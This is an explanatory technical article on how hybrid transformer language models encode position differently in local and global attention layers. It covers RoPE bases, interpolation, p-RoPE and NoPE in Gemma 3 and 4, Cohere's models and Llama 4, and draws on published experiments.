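# Positional encoding differences between local and global layers in hybrid transformers

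## How attention heads use position, and what local and global layers are

Hybrid transformers are language models that combine local and global attention layers. In a local layer, each token (a word or a piece of a word) can use information from only a limited number of recent tokens. In a global layer, it can use information from every earlier token. Developers interleave the two, often with several local layers for each global one, because the mixture needs far less memory and computation on long texts than global layers alone.

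The two kinds of layer often also differ in how they encode position. A transformer needs some way to tell where tokens are relative to one another, and many recent hybrids give this information to the local layers in one form and to the global layers in another form or not at all. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) describe a trend in the global layers of such models from full rotary position encoding to partial rotary encoding to none.

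### Queries, keys and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a running vector for every token, called the residual stream. It starts as a learned representation of the token by itself. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that after L layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it,

h(L) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of (attention output + MLP output).

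A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each token separately, so only attention carries information from one token to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel, where what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

An attention layer contains many heads, which work in parallel. At each position i a head multiplies the stream vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Queries and keys settle where the head reads, and values settle what it carries away. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the attention score is

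sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions in the head. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢₗ), with the sum over all positions l ≤ i.

The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position i. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, so a lead of a few points is enough for one token to get nearly all the weight.

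The causal mask restricts attention at position i to positions l ≤ i. Without it, a model in training could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

### Why attention alone is nearly blind to order

Only the mask in these formulas depends on position. At the full stop in "dog bit man." and in "man bit dog.", a head in the first layer compares the same query with the same four keys and averages the same four values. The order of the terms does not affect a sum, so the head's output is identical for both sentences and does not indicate which noun came first.

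Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) point out in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* that a transformer with neither a mask nor an encoding makes the same prediction after the last token regardless of the order of the tokens before it. Adding layers does not change this. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that masked attention, taken over a whole sequence, is not order-blind. For example, in "dog bit man." the word "man" has two predecessors, and by the second layer its vector contains information from both. In "man bit dog." it comes first, so its vector contains information only from itself. A second-layer head at the full stop therefore reads different vectors in the two sentences.

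So the causal mask does give models some information about order, and they can learn to use it. Zuo and colleagues trained small transformers without positional encoding on tasks that depend on position, such as reversing a string of up to 16 digits, and the models generally reached more than 90% accuracy. Those inputs were only about 20 tokens long, so it remains unclear how precisely a model could track position over thousands of tokens using the mask alone.

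A single head without a positional encoding also cannot reliably pick out the token just before the current one. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves this using a start marker followed by the same word twice. In the first layer, the two copies of the word have identical keys, so the query at the second copy gives both the same score. Each copy can then receive at most half of the attention, whatever the head's weights. In a run of ten identical tokens, each could receive at most a tenth. As Barbero and colleagues stress, the proof does not extend to several layers in sequence, since earlier layers may already have made the two copies different.

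### Rotary position embedding

Most current models handle the problem with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *RoFormer* (Su, Lu et al., 2021) introduced. RoPE changes the queries and keys just before the head compares them and leaves the residual stream unchanged.

It is easiest to follow for a head with two dimensions. The query is then an arrow in the plane, and so is the key. RoPE turns the query at position i through an angle iω and the key at position j through an angle jω, where ω is a fixed frequency in radians per token. Turning an arrow does not change its length. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If that angle was φ before the rotation, it is now φ + iω − jω, and the dot product becomes

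|q| |k| cos((i − j)ω + φ).

The score depends on the two positions only through their difference, i − j, the lag. A query at position 10 and a key at position 7 get the same score that those two vectors would get at positions 1,010 and 1,007.

A real head has many more dimensions, commonly 128 or 256. RoPE splits them into d/2 rotary pairs, each of which turns at its own frequency. Let k now count the pairs, from 0 to d/2 − 1. Pair k has the frequency b^(−2k/d), where the constant b is the base, and the score is a sum over the pairs:

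s(i, j) = Σ Aₖ cos((i − j) · b^(−2k/d) + φₖ).

Here φₖ is the angle between query and key in pair k before rotation, and Aₖ is the product of their lengths in that pair, divided by √d. The content of the two tokens determines Aₖ and φₖ, and position affects the sum only through the lag. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) write the same sum in sines and cosines of the lag in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*.

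A pair makes one full turn every 2π · b^(2k/d) tokens, which is its wavelength. The first pair always has a wavelength of 2π, a little over six tokens, whatever the base. A larger base slows all the others. Su and colleagues' default was 10,000, and later models have gone to 500,000 and beyond. In a head of 128 dimensions the wavelengths, in tokens, come out as follows:

| Rotary pair | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
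|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| k = 16 | 63 | 167 |
| k = 32 | 628 | 4,443 |
| k = 48 | 6,283 | 118,000 |
| k = 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 2.6 million |

The fast pairs turn almost 60 degrees per token, which makes them sensitive to one-token changes in distance. The slowest pair at base 10,000 turns less than one degree over 128 tokens. Within a short window it contributes almost the same score at every distance, so a head can use it to match content almost independently of position.

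RoPE lets an attention head respond to distance but does not force it to favour nearby tokens, and training determines whether the head uses distance. Su and colleagues presented RoPE as making the dependency between tokens decay with distance, and many later writers took this to be why it works. Barbero and colleagues dispute this. The decay appears when the query and key already point the same way, since any rotation then drives them apart. But for queries and keys drawn at random from a normal distribution, they show that the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that makes the score largest at exactly that distance.

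### Local layers, global layers and NoPE

Local layers come in two forms. One uses a sliding window of w tokens, so the query at position i can attend to its own token and the w − 1 before it (lags 0 to w − 1).

Fixed chunking splits the text into consecutive blocks, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens in its own block. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, describe this arrangement in Meta's Llama 4. Modular's *ChunkedCausalMask*, a documentation page for the programming language Mojo, gives an example with chunks of four tokens. The token at position 3 can attend to positions 0 to 3, but the token at position 4 starts a new chunk and can attend only to itself, not even to the token just before it. Real chunks are much longer (Hugging Face's *Llama4* documentation gives 8,192 tokens as the default), so this happens to few tokens.

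Sliding-window and chunked layers also behave differently when stacked. Each sliding-window layer can carry information further forward, so five layers with 128-token windows can carry it up to 5 × 127 = 635 tokens. Chunked layers that all place their boundaries at the same positions cannot pass information across a boundary, however many there are, so the model relies on its global layers for that.

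A global layer restricts attention only with the causal mask. It may use RoPE, like a local layer, or no explicit positional encoding (NoPE), in which case the score is simply qᵢ · kⱼ / √d. Barbero and colleagues proposed an intermediate option, p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the rotary pairs and leaves the rest fixed, so p = 1 gives ordinary RoPE and p = 0 gives NoPE. A NoPE layer adds no positional information when it computes scores, but the vectors it reads may already contain some.

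Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer to save memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of past tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A global layer has to keep them for the whole text, while a sliding-window layer can discard everything older than its window. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) gives figures for an open 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, of which 27 are local with a 128-token window and five are global. Each layer stores 4 KiB per token. If all 32 layers were global, the cache for a text of 256K tokens (about 262,000) would take up 32 GiB. In the hybrid model, the five global layers take up 5 GiB and the 27 local layers add only about 14 MiB in total.

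Local layers also reduce computation. Over a text of that length, a global layer computes roughly a thousand times as many scores as a layer with a 128-token window. The gain for the whole model is smaller because the five global layers and all the MLPs remain. The ZGCM Team measured 1.13 times the throughput of full attention at 4K tokens and 3.94 times at 256K. In short trial runs, the mixed design also matched full attention's training loss of 1.93, but the sequences were only 4,096 tokens long, so these runs cannot show whether anything is lost at long range.

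Converting every global layer of a model to window attention typically causes a serious drop in quality because some layers depend on distant context, according to *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026), a study of how to speed up OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The study therefore converts only the layers that tolerate the change best.

### Previous-token heads and induction

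Some heads attend purely by position. The simplest is the previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it, whatever the two tokens are. It is half of a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs.

Suppose the text so far is

Ana Ruiz thanked Tom because Ana

and each word is one token. A good guess for the next token is "Ruiz". In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Ruiz" attends to "Ana" and writes into the residual stream at "Ruiz" a record that the preceding token was "Ana". In the second layer, a matching head at the final "Ana" has a query that fits keys carrying this record. It attends to "Ruiz", copies it, and raises the probability that "Ruiz" comes next. Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head, and the two heads together form an induction circuit, "circuit" being the usual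 word for a set of components that jointly produce a behaviour. The mechanism does not rely on knowing which words tend to go together. When Elhage and colleagues fed the model random tokens in a repeating sequence, the induction heads still attended to the right places.

The first step requires precise position information, because it attends to the token exactly one position back, but it doesn't require long range. The second step matches on content and may have to reach back thousands of tokens if "Ana Ruiz" first appeared many pages earlier. A hybrid with RoPE in its local layers and NoPE in its global layers seems to provide a suitable kind of layer for each step.

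But the second step can use the first step's result only if it is in the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues note that RoPE does not put positional information there by itself. A head rotates its queries and keys to compare them, but the values it passes on are not rotated. Apart from what the causal mask provides, a global layer without a positional encoding can therefore get positional information only from what heads in earlier layers have written. If only some layers receive position directly, which heads can attend by position, and how does positional information reach the others?

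## Separate rotary bases for local and global layers in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4

Google DeepMind's Gemma models use RoPE in both local and global layers, so every head can attend by position directly. Since Gemma 3, the local layers have kept the original base of 10,000, while the global layers have used a base of one million, which makes almost all of their rotary pairs turn more slowly. Gemma 4 keeps these bases but rotates only a quarter of the pairs in its global layers.

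### From one base to two

Gemma 2, released in July 2024, alternated local and global layers one for one and used a rotary base of 10,000 in both. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), which reports experiments on the 2B and 9B models, lists a window of 4,096 tokens for local layers and 8,192 for global layers. Attention heads in both models have 256 dimensions.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with five local layers for every global one, starting with a local layer, and a 1,024-token window for the local layers. The high share of local layers and the short window both save memory. In a 2B test model reading 32K tokens, making all layers global meant that the KV cache added 60% to memory use, compared with less than 15% when the model had three local layers per global layer and a 1,024-token window.

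The new base relates to context length. Google DeepMind trained Gemma 3 on sequences of 32K tokens and extended the 4B, 12B and 27B models to 128K at the end of pre-training. The 1B model stayed at 32K.

A head of 256 dimensions shows what the bases do. It has 128 rotary pairs, and pair k has a wavelength of 2π · b^(k/128) tokens. (A head of 128 dimensions has half as many pairs over nearly the same range of wavelengths, so the counts below would roughly halve.)

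| Layer | Base | Span in tokens | Slowest wavelength | Pairs with wavelength under 1,024 | Pairs turning less than 90° over the span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, global | 10,000 | 8,192 | 58,500 | 71 | 9 |
| Gemma 3, local | 10,000 | 1,024 | 58,500 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, global, in 32K training | 1 million | 32,768 | 5.6 million | 48 | 35 |
| Gemma 3, global, rescaled for 128K | 1 million | 131,072 | 45 million | 28 | 42 |

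The last column counts the pairs that a head can use to match content across its whole span. If the query and key point the same way in a pair before rotation, and the pair turns by less than 90 degrees over the span, its contribution to the score stays positive at every distance within the span. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, an earlier model, has by far its largest query and key components in the slowest pairs, and they suspect that these pairs carry meaning rather than position.

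With a base of 10,000, a global layer would have no pairs that turn less than 90 degrees over 32K tokens, because even the slowest would turn by about 200 degrees. A base of one million gives it 35 such pairs, close to the 37 that a local layer has over its own window. However, the larger base leaves the global layers with fewer fast pairs for telling short distances apart: 48 complete a full turn within 1,024 tokens, instead of 71.

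### Stretching the global layers to 128K

A larger base does not by itself prepare a model for longer texts. In a Gemma 3 global head, 48 of the 128 pairs make less than one full turn in 32,768 tokens, so a longer text would rotate them to angles that did not occur in training.

Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA, a model trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, unchanged on longer texts. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from about 7 to over 1,000. The model could no longer use even nearby text, and failed to answer a question at position 3,000 when the evidence was at position 2,900. They explain that the attention score is a sum of waves, which can stay small at every distance between tokens that the model has trained on and become huge just outside that range.

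Their remedy, positional interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. To go from a length L to a longer length L′, it replaces each position m with mL/L′ before rotating. If the stretch is by a factor f, the score becomes

s(i, j) = Σ Aₖ cos((i − j) · b^(−2k/d) / f + φₖ).

Distances can now be fractional, such as an eighth of a token, and these fall between distances seen in training. Chen and colleagues proved that the score at a fractional distance stays close to a straight line between the scores at the two neighbouring distances. For a base of 10,000, the score deviates from this line by at most about d/295 times the largest product of query and key lengths in any pair. This bound is about 600 times smaller than the corresponding bound for distances beyond the training range.

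In practice, the 7B LLaMA with interpolation reached a perplexity of 6.95 at 8,192 tokens after 1,000 steps of further training, against 7.69 for a model trained for 10,000 steps at that length without interpolation. Performance on short texts sometimes fell slightly. On a set of mathematical papers, perplexity at the original length rose by 0.01 to 0.05.

Google DeepMind used a similar process on Gemma 3's global layers with a factor of 8, which it says worked well in practice. This factor was larger than the fourfold increase in text length required. With it, a lag of 131,072 tokens produces the angles that a lag of 16,384 produced before. The report's plots of perplexity against text length, before and after rescaling, show that the rescaled models perform well up to 128K tokens and then get worse quickly.

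That decline is a little surprising. With a factor of 8, even a lag of 262,144 tokens produces only angles that occurred in the 32K training, so unfamiliar angles probably do not explain all of it. Dilution may also contribute. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) discusses how, in long texts generally, accumulating irrelevant tokens take attention weight away from the few relevant ones. Rescaling the rotations does not prevent this, but the Gemma 3 report does not test what causes the decline.

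Interpolation slows every pair by the same factor, including pairs that did not need it. The fastest pair in a Gemma 3 global head made over 5,000 turns in 32K tokens of training, so a longer text could not bring it to a new angle. Rescaling lengthens its wavelength from 6.3 tokens to 50, so it turns about 7 degrees per token instead of 57. One token beyond a lag where this pair contributes most, its contribution now drops by 0.8% instead of 46%. This makes it much harder for a global head to single out, for example, the immediately preceding token.

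YaRN, a later refinement of interpolation, avoids most of this. According to *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien et al., 2026), YaRN leaves unchanged any pair that made more than 32 turns within the training length, fully slows any pair that made less than one, and partly slows the rest. It also sharpens attention slightly on long texts. With Gemma 3's numbers, it would leave 48 pairs unchanged, partly slow 32, and fully slow 48.

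Gemma 3 uses position interpolation only in its global layers, where it makes neighboring positions harder to distinguish. The local layers cover at most 1,024 tokens, so they can keep their original rotations and one-token precision. A model with only global layers would lose some of that precision in every layer if it used the same method.

### What models choose when they can learn the frequencies

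The rotary bases of 10,000 and one million were chosen by hand. Two studies in 2026 instead made the frequencies learnable, so that training could pick them.

Wang and colleagues began with a toy task in which a transformer with one layer and one head had to detect whether a marked token lay inside a window of a given width. The head used only a narrow band of its rotary pairs, and the pairs in that band rotated more slowly for wider windows. With four pairs and a window of 32 tokens, it relied almost entirely on one pair. Fourier analysis would predict this pattern, because a sum of waves needs faster waves to pick out a narrower range of positions.

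AdaRoPE gives every head its own learned frequency for each pair of dimensions, and a learned factor that can sharpen the head's attention as the text gets longer. In tests on four models of 430 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, AdaRoPE raised accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by an average of 0.91 points over ordinary RoPE and lowered the training loss by an average of 0.016. The learned frequencies became slower on average in deeper layers.

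The gains were larger when they extended existing models to longer contexts. For Llama-3-8B, which handles 8K tokens, they trained only the frequencies and sharpening factors, using 100 long samples. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, the resulting model scored 51.9 at 64K tokens, compared with 12.8 for the same model with YaRN. At 8K it scored 82.1, compared with 82.4 for the original model and 75.8 with YaRN. When they also trained the weights of both versions further, the gap at 64K narrowed, with scores of 69.1 against 61.6 for YaRN.

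Karypis and colleagues made a much smaller change with LeRoPE, which multiplies each pair's frequency by one learned number. These numbers are shared across all heads and layers, so they add only 32 parameters to a model. In tests on models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, LeRoPE beat RoPE at every size. At the largest size, RoPE would have needed 3.4% more computation to match it.

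What the models learned is more telling than the size of the gain:

- The fast pairs stayed close to their usual frequencies.
- The pairs too slow to be of use within the training length slowed down further, until they hardly turned at all.
- One pair in between came to carry most of the positional signal. Within the training length it lowered scores, most strongly at middle distances and hardly at all at the shortest and longest. Its wavelength was roughly 2.2 times the training length: about 4,200 tokens for a length of 2,048, 9,500 for 4,096 and 18,100 for 8,192.

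The most important positional wavelength grew in step with the span that the heads had to cover, which is good evidence for the idea behind Gemma 3's two bases. It also shows why slow pairs need rescaling. Over the training length, this dominant pair rotates about half a turn and lowers attention scores. Beyond that length it starts to raise them, and without rescaling, LeRoPE's performance collapsed faster than RoPE's on longer texts. Interpolating only that pair prevented the collapse.

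The studies differ on how much heads benefit from having their own frequencies. Karypis and colleagues found that separate frequencies for each layer and head did no better than shared ones. In Wang and colleagues' 430-million-parameter model, sharing frequencies raised AdaRoPE's loss from 2.663 to 2.685, close to RoPE's 2.692. Removing the sharpening factor instead raised it to 2.683. Separate frequencies alone therefore helped little there too, and most of AdaRoPE's benefit came from combining them with the sharpening factor.

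A side experiment by Karypis and colleagues raises the possibility that Gemma 3's local layers might do as well or better with a larger base. They trained a 217-million-parameter model three times with each of several fixed bases, on texts of at most 2,048 tokens. A base of 500,000 gave a lower loss than 10,000 in every run, while a base of 2,048 gave a higher loss than 10,000. A short span may therefore not require a small base, but the result may not carry over to a 1,024-token window, since the model's heads had only 32 rotary pairs and every layer covered the full text. Karypis and colleagues suggest trying learned frequencies in the local layers of hybrid models.

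### Do separate settings help in real hybrids?

Neither Gemma report appears to contain a controlled test of the two bases. In the Gemma 3 experiments, changing the ratio of local to global layers or the window size had little effect on perplexity. The closest tests were done on other models.

*Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) compares four global bases in the last stage of training a hybrid encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors for search. The local base stayed at 10,000. Scores on long-document retrieval were 38.6 with a global base of 20,000, 39.6 with 40,000, 40.1 with 80,000 and 39.3 with 160,000. Scores on two other sets of benchmarks hardly changed. The global base thus matters somewhat for long documents, and a larger one is not always better. The experiment did not include a run with 10,000 in both kinds of layer, so it can't show how much two bases gain over one.

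*Olmo 3* (2025) compared several ways of extending a hybrid transformer to longer texts, applying each either to all layers or to the global layers alone. Applying YaRN to the global layers alone gave the best overall performance.

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three ways of extending context from 8K to 128K tokens. Applying YaRN only in the global layers scored best on RULER, ahead of using a larger base in every layer, and the gap widened with length. With the rotary settings unchanged, performance collapsed past 32K. The report attributes the gap to the larger base disturbing local layers that were already working well. That is plausible, but the two better approaches differ in both the method and the layers changed, so the comparison can't separate those effects, and Olmo 3's comparison is a cleaner test.

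Together, these results are decent evidence for keeping the local layers' rotary base unchanged when a model is extended to a longer context, but much weaker evidence for using two bases from the start of training.

### Gemma 4 stops rotating most of the global pairs

Gemma 4 keeps Gemma 3's two bases and its ratio of five local layers to one global layer, except in the smallest model, where the ratio is four to one (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The local layers still use full RoPE, but the global layers now use p-RoPE with p = 0.25, so only the fastest quarter of their dimension pairs rotate.

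Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, gives the dimensions for the 31B model. It has 50 local layers with a 1,024-token window and heads of 256 dimensions, so its local layers have the same wavelengths as in the Gemma 3 example above. Its 10 global layers have heads of 512 dimensions, or 256 pairs, of which 64 rotate. The slowest of these has a wavelength of

2π · 1,000,000^(63/256) ≈ 188 tokens.

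The other 192 pairs contribute the same amount to the score at any distance. The 64 rotating pairs can still produce a sharp preference for a particular nearby distance, because their contributions can all peak there. At other distances, these contributions fall out of phase and largely cancel. A global head can therefore use the rotating pairs to favour a token 5 positions back over one 50 positions back. At long range, global layers behave much like layers with no positional encoding (NoPE), because the rotating pairs provide no smooth way to rank a token 5,000 positions back above one 50,000 back.

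This also removes the trouble with unfamiliar angles. Even the slowest rotating pair makes about 174 turns in 32,768 tokens, so longer texts introduce no new angles. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) rely on the same property in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. Their hybrids use full RoPE in the local layers and rotate only 64 dimensions of each global head, with a base of 100, so no wavelength exceeds 628 tokens. The training length was increased from 4K to 256K tokens without any rescaling. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) rotates half of each head's dimensions and follows a related rule that the slowest rotating pair must make two full turns within the training length.

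Tokui and colleagues also found that wider global heads improve retrieval. With the total size of the attention layers held fixed, their 3-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9 on a version of RULER with 512-dimensional heads and 35.9 with 128-dimensional heads. Each head rotated 64 dimensions at both widths, so the wider heads also had more unrotated dimensions (448 rather than 64). Some of the benefit may come from these extra unrotated dimensions, which would fit Gemma 4's combination of wide heads and little rotation.

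The design also saves memory, which is the reason the Gemma 4 report stresses. In all but the two smallest models, the global layers have no separate values and reuse the keys. Bainsla explains that an unrotated key dimension is the value multiplied by a fixed weight, so the cache doesn't need to store both. Only the rotated part of the key needs extra space. A cache entry for one head then takes 512 + 128 = 640 numbers instead of 1,024, a saving of 37.5%. In general the saving is (1 − p)/2, where p is the fraction of dimensions rotated, so this layout would save nothing with full RoPE.

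### The evidence for p-RoPE

Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE because even slow rotary pairs eventually rotate by a large angle. They proved that a head with a single rotary pair, whatever its settings, cannot keep nearly all its attention on one chosen token in a long enough text, because rotation will align some other token equally well. Pairs that do not rotate do not have this problem.

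To test the idea, they trained Gemma 2B models from scratch on texts of 8K tokens, changing the encoding in all layers. The base was 10,000 unless stated. The perplexities on two held-out datasets were:

| Encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.25 | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| p-RoPE, p = 0.75 | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
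| Fastest quarter unrotated instead of slowest | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Leaving the slowest quarter unrotated did no harm and perhaps helped slightly, but the gain is doubtful. It is less than 0.001 on FlanV2, and when Karypis and colleagues repeated the comparison in their 217-million-parameter model, the results for p = 0.75 and p = 0.5 were both within the random variation of ordinary RoPE.

At p = 0.25, the value that Gemma 4 uses, both studies found a clear loss, which Karypis and colleagues put at about nine times the variation between runs. This result may not apply to Gemma 4, because the conditions differ in two ways. First, the longest remaining wavelength depends on the base b. It is roughly 2π · b^p, so at p = 0.25 it is around 60 tokens for a base of 10,000 and about three times that for a base of one million. Second, and more importantly, both studies removed the slow rotations from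 every layer, while Gemma 4 keeps them in five layers out of six.

*Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. In models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, rotating only 10% of the dimensions gave practically the same loss as rotating all of them. NoPE did worse, and in some runs its loss spiked and never recovered. Normalizing the queries and keys, as Gemma 4 does, prevented these spikes. The results probably differ because the two methods keep different frequencies. Partial RoPE, as used in models such as GPT-NeoX and Pythia, usually spreads the full range of frequencies over the few dimensions that rotate, so some slow pairs remain. p-RoPE removes the slow pairs. If this explanation is right, a model needs few rotating dimensions, but some of them must rotate slowly, at least when no other layers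 provide slow rotation.

Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 31B scores 66.4 and Gemma 3 27B scores 13.5 on a 128K-token test in which the model has to tell eight similar items apart. These scores don't show whether the encoding contributed to the improvement, because too much else changed between the two models, including the addition of step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

Liu, He and Qiu (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*. They trained hybrids of 376 million to 1 billion parameters on 4K-token texts, with three local layers to each global one, a 128-token window and a RoPE base of 10,000 in both layer types. Removing RoPE from the global layers improved results on long-text tasks within and beyond the training length. Removing rotation from global layers thus seems to help when local layers keep theirs, even though removing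 it everywhere hurts. A base of one million and Gemma 4's p = 0.25 have not been tested in the same models.

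## Global layers without positional encoding in Cohere's models and Llama 4

Cohere and Meta removed rotation from their global layers, making them NoPE layers. *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (Yang, Venkitesh et al., 2025) describes the experiments that led Cohere to this design. Meta has published less about Llama 4, but its announcement and inference code show how the layers work.

### RoPE, NoPE and normalized queries in an 8B model

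Yang and colleagues began with three models of 8 billion parameters, each with 32 global layers of 32 heads. The first used RoPE in every layer, the second used NoPE in every layer, and the third used RoPE with QK normalization (QK-Norm). QK-Norm rescales every query and key to a standard size before the head compares them, and many developers use it to keep training stable.

They trained each model on 750 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on a mixture of texts of 8,192 and 65,536 tokens. For fine-tuning, they raised the rotary base from 10,000 to 2 million in the two models that had one. They then ran standard benchmarks and a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must retrieve one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long irrelevant text. The maximum needle score is 10.

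| | RoPE | RoPE with QK-Norm | NoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.52 | 1.53 | 1.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.6 | 48.2 | 47.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.1 | 80.5 | 76.9 |
| Needle score at 65K tokens | 9.82 | 7.93 | 9.03 |

Using NoPE everywhere made the model worse in general, while QK-Norm mainly hurt retrieval.

To find out why, Yang and colleagues measured where the models attended. They placed the needle near the middle of the text and added up the attention that the tokens of the question and answer gave to each of four segments:

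- **Beginning:** the first ten tokens. A head's weights have to add up to 1, and heads often put attention they have no other use for on these tokens, a pattern known as an attention sink.
- **Needle:** the hidden sentence.
- **End:** the question and answer themselves. Attention here reflects a preference for recent tokens.
- **Context:** all the remaining text.

Attention mass here is the average of the sums over all heads and layers. At every text length, attention mass on the needle was highest in the NoPE model, followed by the RoPE model and then the QK-Norm model.

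Attention mass is only a rough guide to retrieval. The NoPE model attended to the needle more than the RoPE model did but retrieved it less well, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its weaker general ability. The measure also averages over 1,024 heads, and retrieval may need only a few. At 128K tokens, the RoPE model still scored 7.40 with 0.1% of its attention on the needle, about the average that would result if one head attended only to the needle and the rest ignored it.

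### Alternating layers and the division of labour

Because NoPE seemed good at finding distant content and RoPE at everything else, Yang and colleagues trained a model that alternated NoPE and RoPE layers. Every layer still attended to the full context. They pre-trained the model with a rotary base of 10,000, then fine-tuned separate copies with different bases.

In the copy that kept the base of 10,000, the two kinds of layer attended very differently. For texts of 32K tokens, the attention mass was:

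| Layers | Beginning | Needle | Context | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE model, all layers | 0.354 | 0.020 | 0.434 | 0.192 |
| Alternating model, NoPE layers | 0.328 | 0.077 | 0.567 | 0.029 |
| Alternating model, RoPE layers | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 0.681 | 0.314 |

The NoPE layers gave the needle almost four times as much attention as the ordinary RoPE model's layers did, and gave little to the end. The hybrid model's RoPE layers gave almost no attention to the needle or the beginning, and more to the end than the ordinary model did. They also gave a large share to the context, but this segment includes the text just before the question, so they did not necessarily attend to distant tokens.

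Yang and colleagues call this a division of labour. Nothing in the training required it, since the RoPE layers had no window and the training objective did not reward specialisation.

The presence of NoPE layers seems to have changed what the RoPE layers learned, since the difference from the ordinary RoPE model remains without the small base. The ordinary model had a base of 2 million after fine-tuning. In a copy of the alternating model fine-tuned at the same base, the RoPE layers still gave the needle only 0.005 of their attention, against 0.020 in the ordinary model, and gave more to the end (0.261 against 0.192).

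The NoPE layers also lost a smaller share of their attention to the needle as texts grew longer. Between 8K and 128K tokens, it fell by about half, from 0.095 to 0.044, while in the ordinary RoPE model it fell from 0.033 to 0.001.

### The effect of a larger base and of a window

Developers usually raise the rotary base to prepare a RoPE model for longer texts. In the alternating model this made retrieval worse:

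| Base at fine-tuning | Needle score at 128K | Needle attention in NoPE layers at 32K | End attention in RoPE layers at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.04 | 0.0765 | 0.314 |
| 100,000 | 7.46 | 0.0778 | 0.297 |
| 2 million | 7.02 | 0.0712 | 0.261 |
| 4 million | 6.20 | 0.0369 | 0.223 |

Yang and colleagues argue that a larger base lets the RoPE layers attend further back, which brings irrelevant material into the residual stream and makes it harder for the NoPE layers to match queries with keys. The steady fall in attention to the end of the input fits this explanation. The NoPE layers' attention to the needle fits it less well, because it hardly changed up to a base of 2 million while the score fell by a whole point.

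Unfamiliar rotation angles could be another cause, since the test texts were twice as long as the longest fine-tuning texts. With a base of 10,000, every rotary pair makes at least one full turn within 65,536 tokens, so longer texts add no new angles. With a base of 4 million, 25 of the 64 pairs do not complete a turn. But unfamiliar angles can't be the only cause, because even at 8K tokens, well within the fine-tuning length, needle attention in the NoPE layers was lower with a base of 4 million (0.055) than with 10,000 (0.095).

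If attention to distant tokens in the RoPE layers does harm, limiting those layers to a window should help. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy with a RoPE base of 10,000 and a window of 8,192 tokens in its RoPE layers. The needle score at 128K rose from 8.04 to 9.56, compared with 7.40 for the ordinary RoPE model. The NoPE layers' attention to the needle at 128K barely changed (0.044 without the window, 0.047 with it), so the gain probably came from the RoPE layers no longer adding information from distant tokens to the residual stream, rather than from better retrieval by the NoPE layers.

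### Cohere's final design

The final design has three local layers with RoPE and a 4,096-token window, followed by one global NoPE layer. Yang and colleagues also tried one and seven local layers per global layer and judged three the best balance of quality and efficiency. They left out QK-Norm, which Cohere's earlier Command R+ had used.

They trained an 8B model of this kind and a RoPE model with only global layers on 5 trillion tokens each, extending the context length of both from 8K to 32K and then 128K tokens towards the end of training. They had to raise the RoPE model's base at each extension, to 1 million and then 8 million. The hybrid's base stayed the same, because its local layers attend only within their window and its global layers have no positional encoding to rescale.

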